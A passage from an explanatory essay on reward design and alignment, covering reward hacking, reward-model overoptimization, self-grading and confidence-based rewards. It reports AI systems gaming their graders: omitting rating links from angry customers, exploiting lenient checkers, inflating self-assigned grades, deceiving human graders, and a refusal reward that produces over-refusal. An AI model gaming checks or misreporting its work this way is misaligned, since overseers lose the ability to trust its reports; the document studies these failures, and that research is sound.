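Σⱼ 𝔼[Rⱼ(now) + γRⱼ(next step) + γ²Rⱼ(the step after) + …]

The sum covers every individual j that the system knows, and Rⱼ is that individual's reward function. The system therefore tries to raise the expected return of everyone it knows.

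The model cannot observe other people's rewards, so Hewson assumes that they resemble its own. In a conversation, the model writes a message, then swaps the name labels to put itself in the other person's place. It predicts how that person will reply and estimates how rewarding the exchange is for them. That estimate becomes the reward for the original message. Hewson reports no experiments and leaves open how a model would infer the reward functions of people who differ from it.

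The formula has a problem when a drug could make a person content. Suppose ordinary life gives someone a reward of 5 a day and the drug would give 10. With γ at 0.9, the returns are 50 and 100, so the objective favours the drug. The person may refuse it, but whether the refusal affects the return depends on what "reward function" means. If it means a signal in the brain, the refusal hardly counts. If it means what the person wants, the refusal counts today, but after a week on the drug the person may want nothing else. Since most of the sum comes from future rewards, the drug may still give the higher return.

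*AI Alignment and Human Reward* argues in partial defence that people find progress in learning rewarding, so a life with a high reward would include knowledge, new abilities and perhaps achievement. This may well be true of the lives people can lead now. But a capable system would search for other possibilities, and the rats that could stimulate their own brains neglected food.

Opposed interests are also a problem. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last heater in the warehouse, and it is worth 6 to Ana and 5 to Ben. The objective gives it to Ana. If the same thing happens every winter, Ana gets the heater every time, because the formula has no term for fairness. The two numbers may not even be comparable. Multiplying all of Ben's rewards by 10 would not change which policy is best for him, so a system that watched his choices could not tell whether the heater was worth 5 or 50 to him, although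 Ana gets it in the first case and Ben in the second.

The total includes only "every individual that the system knows", so strangers count for nothing. If an unhappy person adds a negative number to the total, the system also has a reason to avoid meeting unhappy people.

Finally, the system may estimate someone's reward function wrongly. For example, a medical assistant that finds long explanations rewarding might assume that a frightened patient does too. Suppose a short, reassuring explanation is worth 3 to the assistant and 6 to the patient, while a long one is worth 8 to the assistant. The assistant gives the long one and credits itself with 8, although it is worth only 2 to the patient.

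Errors like this matter more when the system has many options. Suppose it considers 100 plans and correctly estimates the value of 99 of them at 5. It estimates the last one at 9, but that plan is worth −3. A system that maximises its estimate will choose the one plan it is wrong about. Making the system more capable may improve its estimates, but it also lets the system consider more plans, any of which it might overestimate.

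### Learning to approve of oneself

A designer could instead let the system learn what people approve of. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models this on a child who keeps following a caregiver's values after the caregiver leaves the room.

Their agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward costs 0.045, and a caregiver gives the agent 0.4 whenever it reaches the square. During this time, the agent also trains a second network to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, and the prediction takes over as the reward. The agent's total reward at each step is

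U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the agent's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise.

Without the prediction, the agent soon stopped going to the square, which makes sense because a four-step trip earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 while the caregiver is there and −0.18 after the caregiver leaves. An agent that rewarded itself with its own prediction kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

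The internal reward also helped in new situations. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, then gave them five. Agents that then learned from their internal reward did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had expected the reward might generalise better than the policy, since predicting the reward for a single action is easier than planning a whole route.

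In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a different player reached the square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the agent could move it. After the caregiver left, the agent with an internal reward kept clearing the path, while the agent without one stopped helping.

The method failed when the agent learned too little from its caregiver. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predicting network on a twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver, the agent hacked the reward that it had learned for itself. Its internal reward rose, but the agent reached the square less often. In one example it went round in loops because the network rewarded moves that did not lead to the square.

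Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence once the improvement from more feedback would no longer justify the burden of getting it. But someone has to judge how good the internal reward is by then, and the agent's own score is unreliable because it rose while the agent was failing. Even with plenty of data, an agent can learn the wrong goal. If the caregiver had praised it for moving the boulder, it might have concluded that the goal was to move boulders.

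These experiments show that a learned internal reward can preserve helpful behaviour under fairly easy conditions. The goal was always a green square, the caregiver never made a mistake, and the agent could not influence the caregiver. Unlearning is also a problem only for a system that keeps learning after the approval stops, so it does not affect a language model with fixed weights.

### Rewards modelled on human social drives

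Steven Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts from the fact that people sometimes turn out kind and honest. If innate drives help to make them so, a designer might be able to write similar drives into the reward function of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, a powerful version of the planning agent with a demon that edits its desires.

Byrnes proposes two such drives. With *Sympathy Reward*, the agent gets a positive reward when it thinks a friend feels pleasure and a negative one when it thinks the friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* works the same way, but applies when the friend is thinking about the agent. Byrnes argues that in people it grows into pride, a self-image and a wish to live up to social norms. The designer could leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

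Sympathy alone has the same weakness as Hewson's formula. Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval could prevent this, because an agent that takes pride in respecting people's wishes does not drug them against their will. But an agent that mainly wants admiration could get it by deceiving or brainwashing people. Byrnes suspects that learning to seem honest is easier than learning to be honest, and would therefore prefer the AI's pride in honesty to grow out of an innate dislike of being confused.

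Both drives depend on what the agent is thinking, unlike the rewards used by Tennant and colleagues and by Rong and Kleiman-Weiner. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes argues that rewards based only on outward behaviour always make brain-like systems badly misaligned. The designer would therefore have to find the AI's concepts of human feelings inside its model of the world and connect the reward to them. Byrnes would like a detailed account of human emotions to work from, but none exists.

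An AI could understand what its designer meant without adopting it as a goal. Byrnes borrows an example in which aliens prove that they created humanity and intended people to eat their children. People would fully understand this intention and still refuse to adopt it.

Byrnes writes that "nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem, and neither do I". One reason is that the AI has to sympathise with the right things, and it might instead spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or care as little about people as most people care about bacteria. Another is that human honesty may depend partly on the chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful AI would not face. Byrnes thinks pride in being honest could survive such an imbalance, but only with the right design.

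The strength of the drives also matters, because sympathy could be too weak to have any effect or so strong that it overwhelms everything else. Some setting in between should work, but nobody knows what it is. Even then, an AI that wanted people to feel pleasure and also respected social norms might slowly change the norms until they allowed putting people on heroin drips. Byrnes replies that an AI with foresight could notice this drift and object to it, though this is only a hope. The proposal rests on a tentative theory of how human drives work, and nobody has built a system that could test it.

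Byrnes also has not resolved a dilemma about when to stop teaching the AI. Suppose its designers label some actions honest and others dishonest, and these labels shape what it wants. If they keep adding labels, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant, and the AI will learn the mistakes. If they stop, the AI will go on learning about the world, and the values it took from the old labels may gradually come to mean something else.

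## Reward models as a stand-in for what people want

Reward models learn to score answers from people's comparisons, so people only need to recognise a good answer when they see one, without writing a formula for qualities such as kindness. They are the most common attempt to satisfy premise 3, and they work for tasks such as summarising a text, where nobody can write down a rule for quality. But a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its score is still a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

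### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If the first is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return.

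Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Rewarding the robot for cleaning both the attic and the bedroom removes the problem, as long as it either always cleans a room or never does. Any change that raises the proxy reward then leaves the true reward at least as high. The problem returns if the robot can clean a room on some days and skip it on others. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days earns a proxy reward of 0.5 a day and a true reward of 1.5. Cleaning only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, earns 0.6 on both measures.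 The second policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, though it is much worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that once a system can use every policy of this kind, a pair of reward functions is safe from this problem only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order.

Almost every reward in use fails this test, because a proxy counts as hackable if any harmful switch exists, even one that training would never make. Skalse and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed fails even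 this test as a proxy for good traffic. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but the policy that maximised it earned less true reward than human driving.

### How far a developer can push a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how much training against a reward model is too much. Measuring this with human judges would have taken a very large number of comparisons, so the researchers instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

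They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved the model from its original behaviour, they used the *KL divergence*. This takes the answers the model now gives and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. With d as the square root of that figure, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

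best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls to zero when d is 4, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the original model's. Reaching a d of 4 would take about 24 million answers, so best-of-n is a fairly gentle method. In general, the gain from best-of-n returns to zero at twice the distance where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

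Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, also correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Some of the gap between proxy and gold comes from random error. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise that varies just as much, an answer 4 points above average on the proxy will be only about 2 points above average on the gold score. But with well-behaved noise of this kind, the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy did. The gold score fell, so the proxies must have had worse errors than that.

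Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the original behaviour had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now have one. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

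σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. At best, one can pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

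With p at 0.01 and K large, the gain is at most 3.9σ from 100,000 comparisons and 5.4σ from 100 million. The formula also implies that K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of M, because any further optimisation exploits the proxy's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so returns clearly diminish, but the exact form of the curve is less certain. The judge was again a model, so the rule remains untested on human preferences.

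In practice, then, developers have to stop training against the reward model while the system is still fairly close to its original behaviour. This weakens the case for incentives a little, because much of the system's good conduct comes from the text it learned to imitate before anyone rewarded it.

### Confusing means with ends

The gold model's labels always matched its own reward, but people's choices may not match theirs, because those choices also depend on what people expect to happen next. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste of vegetables but want to be healthy. An assistant that misses this will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can ruin a system's behaviour.

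Their example has three states, which fit the warehouse well. Most of the time the robot waits for an urgent order, which has a 1 in 98 chance of arriving at each step. It then carries the order to the packing bench, where it gets in people's way and receives a penalty of 1. On the next step it can either dispatch the order for a reward of 100 and go back to waiting, or stay at the bench.

A full cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the reward model gives 5 points for being at the bench, because good things tend to follow from there, and is correct about everything else:

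| What the robot does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dispatches every order | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Stays at the bench with the first order | −1 | 5 |

The best policy under the proxy is to stay at the bench forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. This happens even though the 5 points for being at the bench are only a twentieth of what a dispatch is worth. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and comes up rarely enough.

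They also explain how the confusion arises. Suppose people compare short clips of the robot and prefer the one that ends at the bench because they expect a dispatch to follow. The usual training method assumes that their choice depends only on the rewards within each clip. If each clip shows a single step, and both start from the same state, the method learns the *value* of each state, meaning the reward still to come, and treats it as the reward. This happens even with unlimited data. Longer clips produce a mixture of value and reward.

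In 2018, researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave points for being about to succeed.

The potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues avoid this trap. If the bench had a potential of 5, then without discounting the robot would gain 5 points on arriving, get nothing for staying, and lose 5 on leaving. But a designer can use these bonuses only after working out which part of the learned reward is really value, and the designer can't tell that from the comparisons.

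### A reward that went wrong in combination

A language model can do the judging instead of people. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tried this in NetHack, a difficult dungeon-exploration game. They showed pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens", to the language model Llama 2 and asked which message in each pair was the better sign. They trained a reward model on its choices, then trained an agent on the reward model's scores.

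An agent trained only on this internal reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. The first agent killed more monsters and survived longer, while the second rushed downwards into danger. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards did better still.

This reward, like the one for waiting at the bench, favours events that usually lead to something good, such as opening a door. Klissarov and colleagues note that it resembles a value function. It shrinks with repetition, as the impact-based bonuses do, so an agent gains little by opening the same door over and over.

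The problem appeared in a task that awards 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, while no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill the monster and eat its corpse, which contains a hallucinogen. While hallucinating, it stood peacefully beside another monster until that monster happened to look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success used the same altered screen, so it awarded the points.

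Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". The flaw was in the game's own reward, but an agent trained on that reward alone never found it because it could not survive long enough. Training with the internal reward as well gave the agent the skill to do so. When Llama 2 was given a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle. A designer who tested each reward separately would have found nothing wrong with either, and would have had no reason to expect the wording to matter.

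### Measurements from 2026

Recent systems still exploit their graders, though how often depends heavily on the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work, but it can avoid a bad rating by leaving the link out when a customer is angry. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the checking program accepts any text of the right length.

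Every leading model tested exploited the scoring at least occasionally in most of the situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. All of these models now have successors.

The researchers also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, it rose by 301 per cent in the programming situations and 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because a few of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The rates alone do not reveal the models' motives.

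When the researchers told the models not to use the exploit, the rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to begin with. The rate fell almost to zero in a sales task, but much less in the programming tasks. The instruction therefore corrected some of the behavior that a reward had probably caused. Outside an experiment, though, a developer often does not know which exploit to forbid.

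Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward. Their models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only whether the model refused. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. A model that cannot tell whether a request is risky does better by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third, so training with this reward leads it to refuse many harmless questions.

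A much larger model then judged how many of the trained models' answers were reward hacking:

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuse or answer | 42.6% | 18.3% |
| Also matches words in a reference answer | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Also matches words for things in the image | 27.7% | 14.1% |

A larger model and a better reward each helped. But with the simplest reward, even the largest model gave worse answers after reinforcement learning than before it in 54.9 per cent of cases. The third reward used more information than the second but did slightly worse at both model sizes, because a model could earn points by naming objects without using them in its answer.

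When Yao and colleagues had a capable model check the use of the image, hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that how reliable the check is matters more than the amount of information. That is plausible, but they ran this last test on questions about charts, so the change of task could explain some of the difference.

Robots can exploit mistakes in how a reward model interprets what it sees. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots that began with random movements. The only reward was a model's estimate, from video, of how close the robot was to finishing its task. The robots reached a success rate of 50 per cent on 7 of 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5 with Gemini, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a much smaller model trained for this job.

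The judges also failed in different ways. In a review of 100 attempts, the main problem was wrongly detected success in 42 per cent of GPT-5's failures, 38 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's and 9 per cent of SOLE-R1's. The general-purpose models would mistake an object hidden from view for one the robot had lifted, and the robots learned to produce such views. SOLE-R1 more often failed by missing a brief event, such as a button press, which left the robot with too little reward to learn from.

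### Whether better reward models would solve the problem

The obvious response to these problems is to build better reward models, and SOLE-R1 supports it. Part of its advantage came from training on failures. When Schroeder and colleagues instead trained a version on successful demonstrations, with some of the video reversed to imitate mistakes, robots fooled it much more often.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models also help, and that a larger language model did not exploit a given proxy any faster than a smaller one. The second result is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but in *Motif* a more capable agent reached a flaw that a weaker one never did. A larger reward model also cannot correct a reward for the wrong behavior, such as refusing too often.

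Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately. Suppose three of them score a strange answer 9, 2 and 3. If the developer uses the lowest score, the system loses most of the reward it would have gained by fooling the first model. This doesn't correct mistakes that all three models share, which can happen if the people who made the comparisons all tended to prefer longer answers. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, one of which found that they did not eliminate it. Yao and colleagues report the same of work on image generation.

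Developers can also update the reward model by collecting new comparisons of the answers that the trained model now gives. This corrects the exploits that people notice and keeps the data relevant to the model's current behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, with its repair method, the best policy under the repaired reward is never worse than a reference policy when judged by the true reward. This rules out hacking under the lenient definition in *Correlated Proxies*, but the policy can still be far from what the designer wanted. Repeated updating can also be dangerous. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan in which rounds of retraining end in a collapse of alignment.

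None of these remedies would fix the reward model of the robot at the packing bench. That model was wrong because its training method relied on a false assumption about what people's choices meant, and more comparisons would only reinforce the same mistake. Fixing it requires a better account of how people choose, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate means from ends perfectly.

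People's judgements can also be wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to deceive human graders. A reward model that predicted those graders' judgements perfectly would give the deceptive answers high scores, and new comparisons from the same graders would support those scores.

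## Rewards a model gives itself

Human graders are slow, expensive and fallible, and they may be unable to judge the work of a system with more knowledge than they have. Some researchers therefore let the model supply its own reward, either by grading its answers or by measuring its confidence in them. This saves a lot of labour but puts both premises 3 and 4 at risk, because the model's score for an answer may be wrong, and the model can raise that score without improving the answer.

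### Why setting the score beats doing the task

Africa and Ting prove a lemma about systems that can control how their reward is measured. The lemma assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that one action is always available to the system and earns an average reward of 1 whatever the state of the world. It also assumes that actions which work only through the task earn at most r on average, where r is below 1.

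A system that takes the controlling action forever earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. Now suppose the system does the task once and then behaves as well as it can. It earns at most r on the first step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The loss from doing the task once is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

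which is always greater than zero.

Suppose the warehouse robot receives an average reward of 0.8 a step for careful work and 1 a step for writing a perfect score into its file. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, writing the score forever gives a discounted return of 10. Working for one step and then writing the score forever gives 0.8 + 9 = 9.8, so even one step of honest work lowers the robot's return.

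The conclusion of this proof follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it applies to the best policy, which training may never find. But a language model that grades itself meets those assumptions almost automatically. It produces an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. It can always give itself a 1, the maximum reward, even if the answer is nonsense.

### Grade inflation in two small models

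Africa and Ting tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, accuracy meant overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of these conditions:

| Condition | Model grades itself | Source of the reward |
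|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades were its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the external score was the reward, the reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

Grade inflation, meaning the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for self-graded summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a sure reward is more attractive when the model can barely tell how good its answer is. Summary grades were also inflated by about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade had no effect on the reward, so the model was already overconfident. On the other two tasks, inflation in that condition was close to zero or negative. The condition's name is slightly misleading, because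 it doesn't reward accurate grades.

Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got 75 per cent of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting think a capable model may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add together. A simpler explanation is that the quality of the answer had no effect on the reward, so training did not push the model to lose a skill it already had.

Like other reward hacking, grade inflation does not show that a model wants its reward. Both models are small by current standards, and raising a grade is about the simplest kind of wireheading. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do it less obviously. Africa and Ting also warn that ignoring the grade during training may not be enough, because a model that knows its grades affect whether people trust or deploy it has another reason to inflate them.

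### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Developers can also calculate a grade from the model's behaviour instead of asking the model for one. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the model tends to be more confident when it is right, those probabilities contain some information about the answer's quality.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called *self-certainty*:

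self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ D(U ‖ pₜ)

D(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/V) Σᵥ log[V × pₜ(v)]

T is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. U is the uniform distribution, which makes every token equally likely. The formula therefore measures how far the model's predictions are, on average, from uniform. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The score doesn't depend on whether the likelier token is the right one.

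A closely related reward is the average entropy of the model's predictions with a minus sign in front:

entropy reward = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

H is the entropy at each position, so the reward is highest when the next token is completely predictable, unlike a curiosity reward, which favors unpredictable outcomes.

A third method has the model answer the same question N times and takes a vote:

majority-vote reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common of the N answers, otherwise 0

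This works for mathematics, where a program can easily tell whether two answers agree. It is harder to apply to an essay.

### When the right answer is in the minority

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60 per cent. In a large enough sample, the wrong answer wins the majority vote, so every wrong answer earns a reward of 1 and every right answer earns 0.

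He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. They include the usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, with a strength of β. If p is the probability of the winning answer, the best policy under this reward changes it to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β at 1, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the winning answer by e, or about 2.72:

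| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

The average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.99 as the model stops giving the right answer. If the model had started with the right answer 60 per cent of the time, the reward would have risen in exactly the same way, but the model would have ended up almost always right. A developer who watches only the reward cannot tell these cases apart.

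With small samples, a lucky start could reverse the process. In a vote among nine answers, the right one would win about 27 per cent of the time at first.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the winning answer approaches 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning and every update makes some progress. If each round reaches the best policy, as in the table, the odds against the winning answer are multiplied by e^(−1/β) every round, so they approach zero. Real training goes only part of the way in each round, so it takes longer to reach the same result. The researchers call this *sharpening*, because the model ends up concentrating on whatever it already preferred.

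They checked the theorem on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers per vote. On one problem, the most common answer's share rose from 12.7 per cent after the first step to 99.8 per cent after the fiftieth. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a reward for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training did not change whether the preferred answer was correct.

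Sharpening can still improve a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on 70 questions and 40 per cent of the time on another 30, for an overall accuracy of 54 per cent. After sharpening, it always gets the first 70 right and the last 30 wrong, so its accuracy rises to 70 per cent. But the developer could have reached the same accuracy without any training by asking the model each question many times and taking the most common answer.

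### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues named their method Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems using only self-certainty as the reward. They compared it with models that learned from the correct answers or from majority votes. The percentages of correct results were:

| Reward | School maths | Harder maths | Writing code | Reasoning about code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
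| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for self-certainty worked almost as well in mathematics as rewarding it for correct answers, and better in programming, although none of the training problems involved code. The self-certainty model also improved faster at first, and was ahead on both mathematics tests after ten updates.

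A smaller version of the model, which at first answered these prompts with repetitive nonsense, improved from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on school mathematics. It could hardly have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so it must already have had much of the ability but no reliable way to use it.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at such gains and supports this explanation. The same 3-billion-parameter model was trained and then tested on about 500 problems that required the answer in a particular format. Over 20 updates, the number of correct answers in that format rose from 260 to 288. The number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the model had learned to format its answers properly but had not improved at mathematics.

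By the fortieth update, the total had fallen to 261. (The text of the paper gives 235, which appears to be the number of wrong answers.) With longer training on self-certainty, accuracy on these problems changed as follows:

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
| Same model, already tuned to follow instructions | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |
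| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The instruction-tuned model gained nothing, which makes sense if the early improvement came mostly from learning to follow the format. The model specialized in mathematics kept improving, and Zhang and colleagues think its stronger knowledge protected it. One of their other models was also well above its starting accuracy after 80 updates with an entropy reward, so the decline does not always come quickly.

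They attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became more than a third less frequent in one model's answers. When asked for the remainder of a long polynomial division, that model originally found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with an entropy reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80, it added five numbers incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

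### Why accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. found the same pattern with five rewards of this kind. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority-vote answers at first worked as well as training on the correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the batch size, the number of answers per question, the randomness of the answers and the penalty for changing the model's behaviour, but nearly every setting ended in decline. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 updates, roughly four passes through the problems.

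The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined most gradually with self-certainty and majority voting. Another reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each score 0.35 and twenty score 0.12, so the model learned to give very short answers. The entropy rewards are averaged over all tokens, and the model learned to raise them by repeating predictable text.

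Sharpening alone does not explain why accuracy can fall so far. The theorem treats each question separately, and it implies that a model starting at 54 per cent in the earlier example should settle at 70. A real model uses the same weights for every question. If it answered "7" to all of them, its answers would always match and it would earn the full majority-vote reward. In an extreme test, He and colleagues held one round of votes on 1,024 problems and kept training on the results. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on problems from three other sources fell to zero.

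With confidence rewards, there is also the danger that a rare answer may be the most confident one. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, construct a simple case in which a model can begin its answer in three ways. The most common beginning is wrong and leads to a hesitant continuation. The second is right and leads to a fairly confident one. The third is wrong, very rare and leads to a very confident one. The continuations have certainty scores of 0, 1 and 2. Training multiplies the probability of each beginning by e^(θ × score) and rescales, with θ growing as training continues:

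| θ | Hesitant and wrong | Fairly confident and right | Very confident and wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 5 | under 1% | 11% | 88% |

Accuracy rises while the right answer replaces the low-confidence one, then falls as the very high-confidence wrong answer replaces both. Average self-certainty keeps increasing even as accuracy falls. In the majority-vote theorem, by contrast, the answer that is most common at the start always replaces the others. He et al. themselves say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis from the other confidence rewards.

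### What determines when a model collapses

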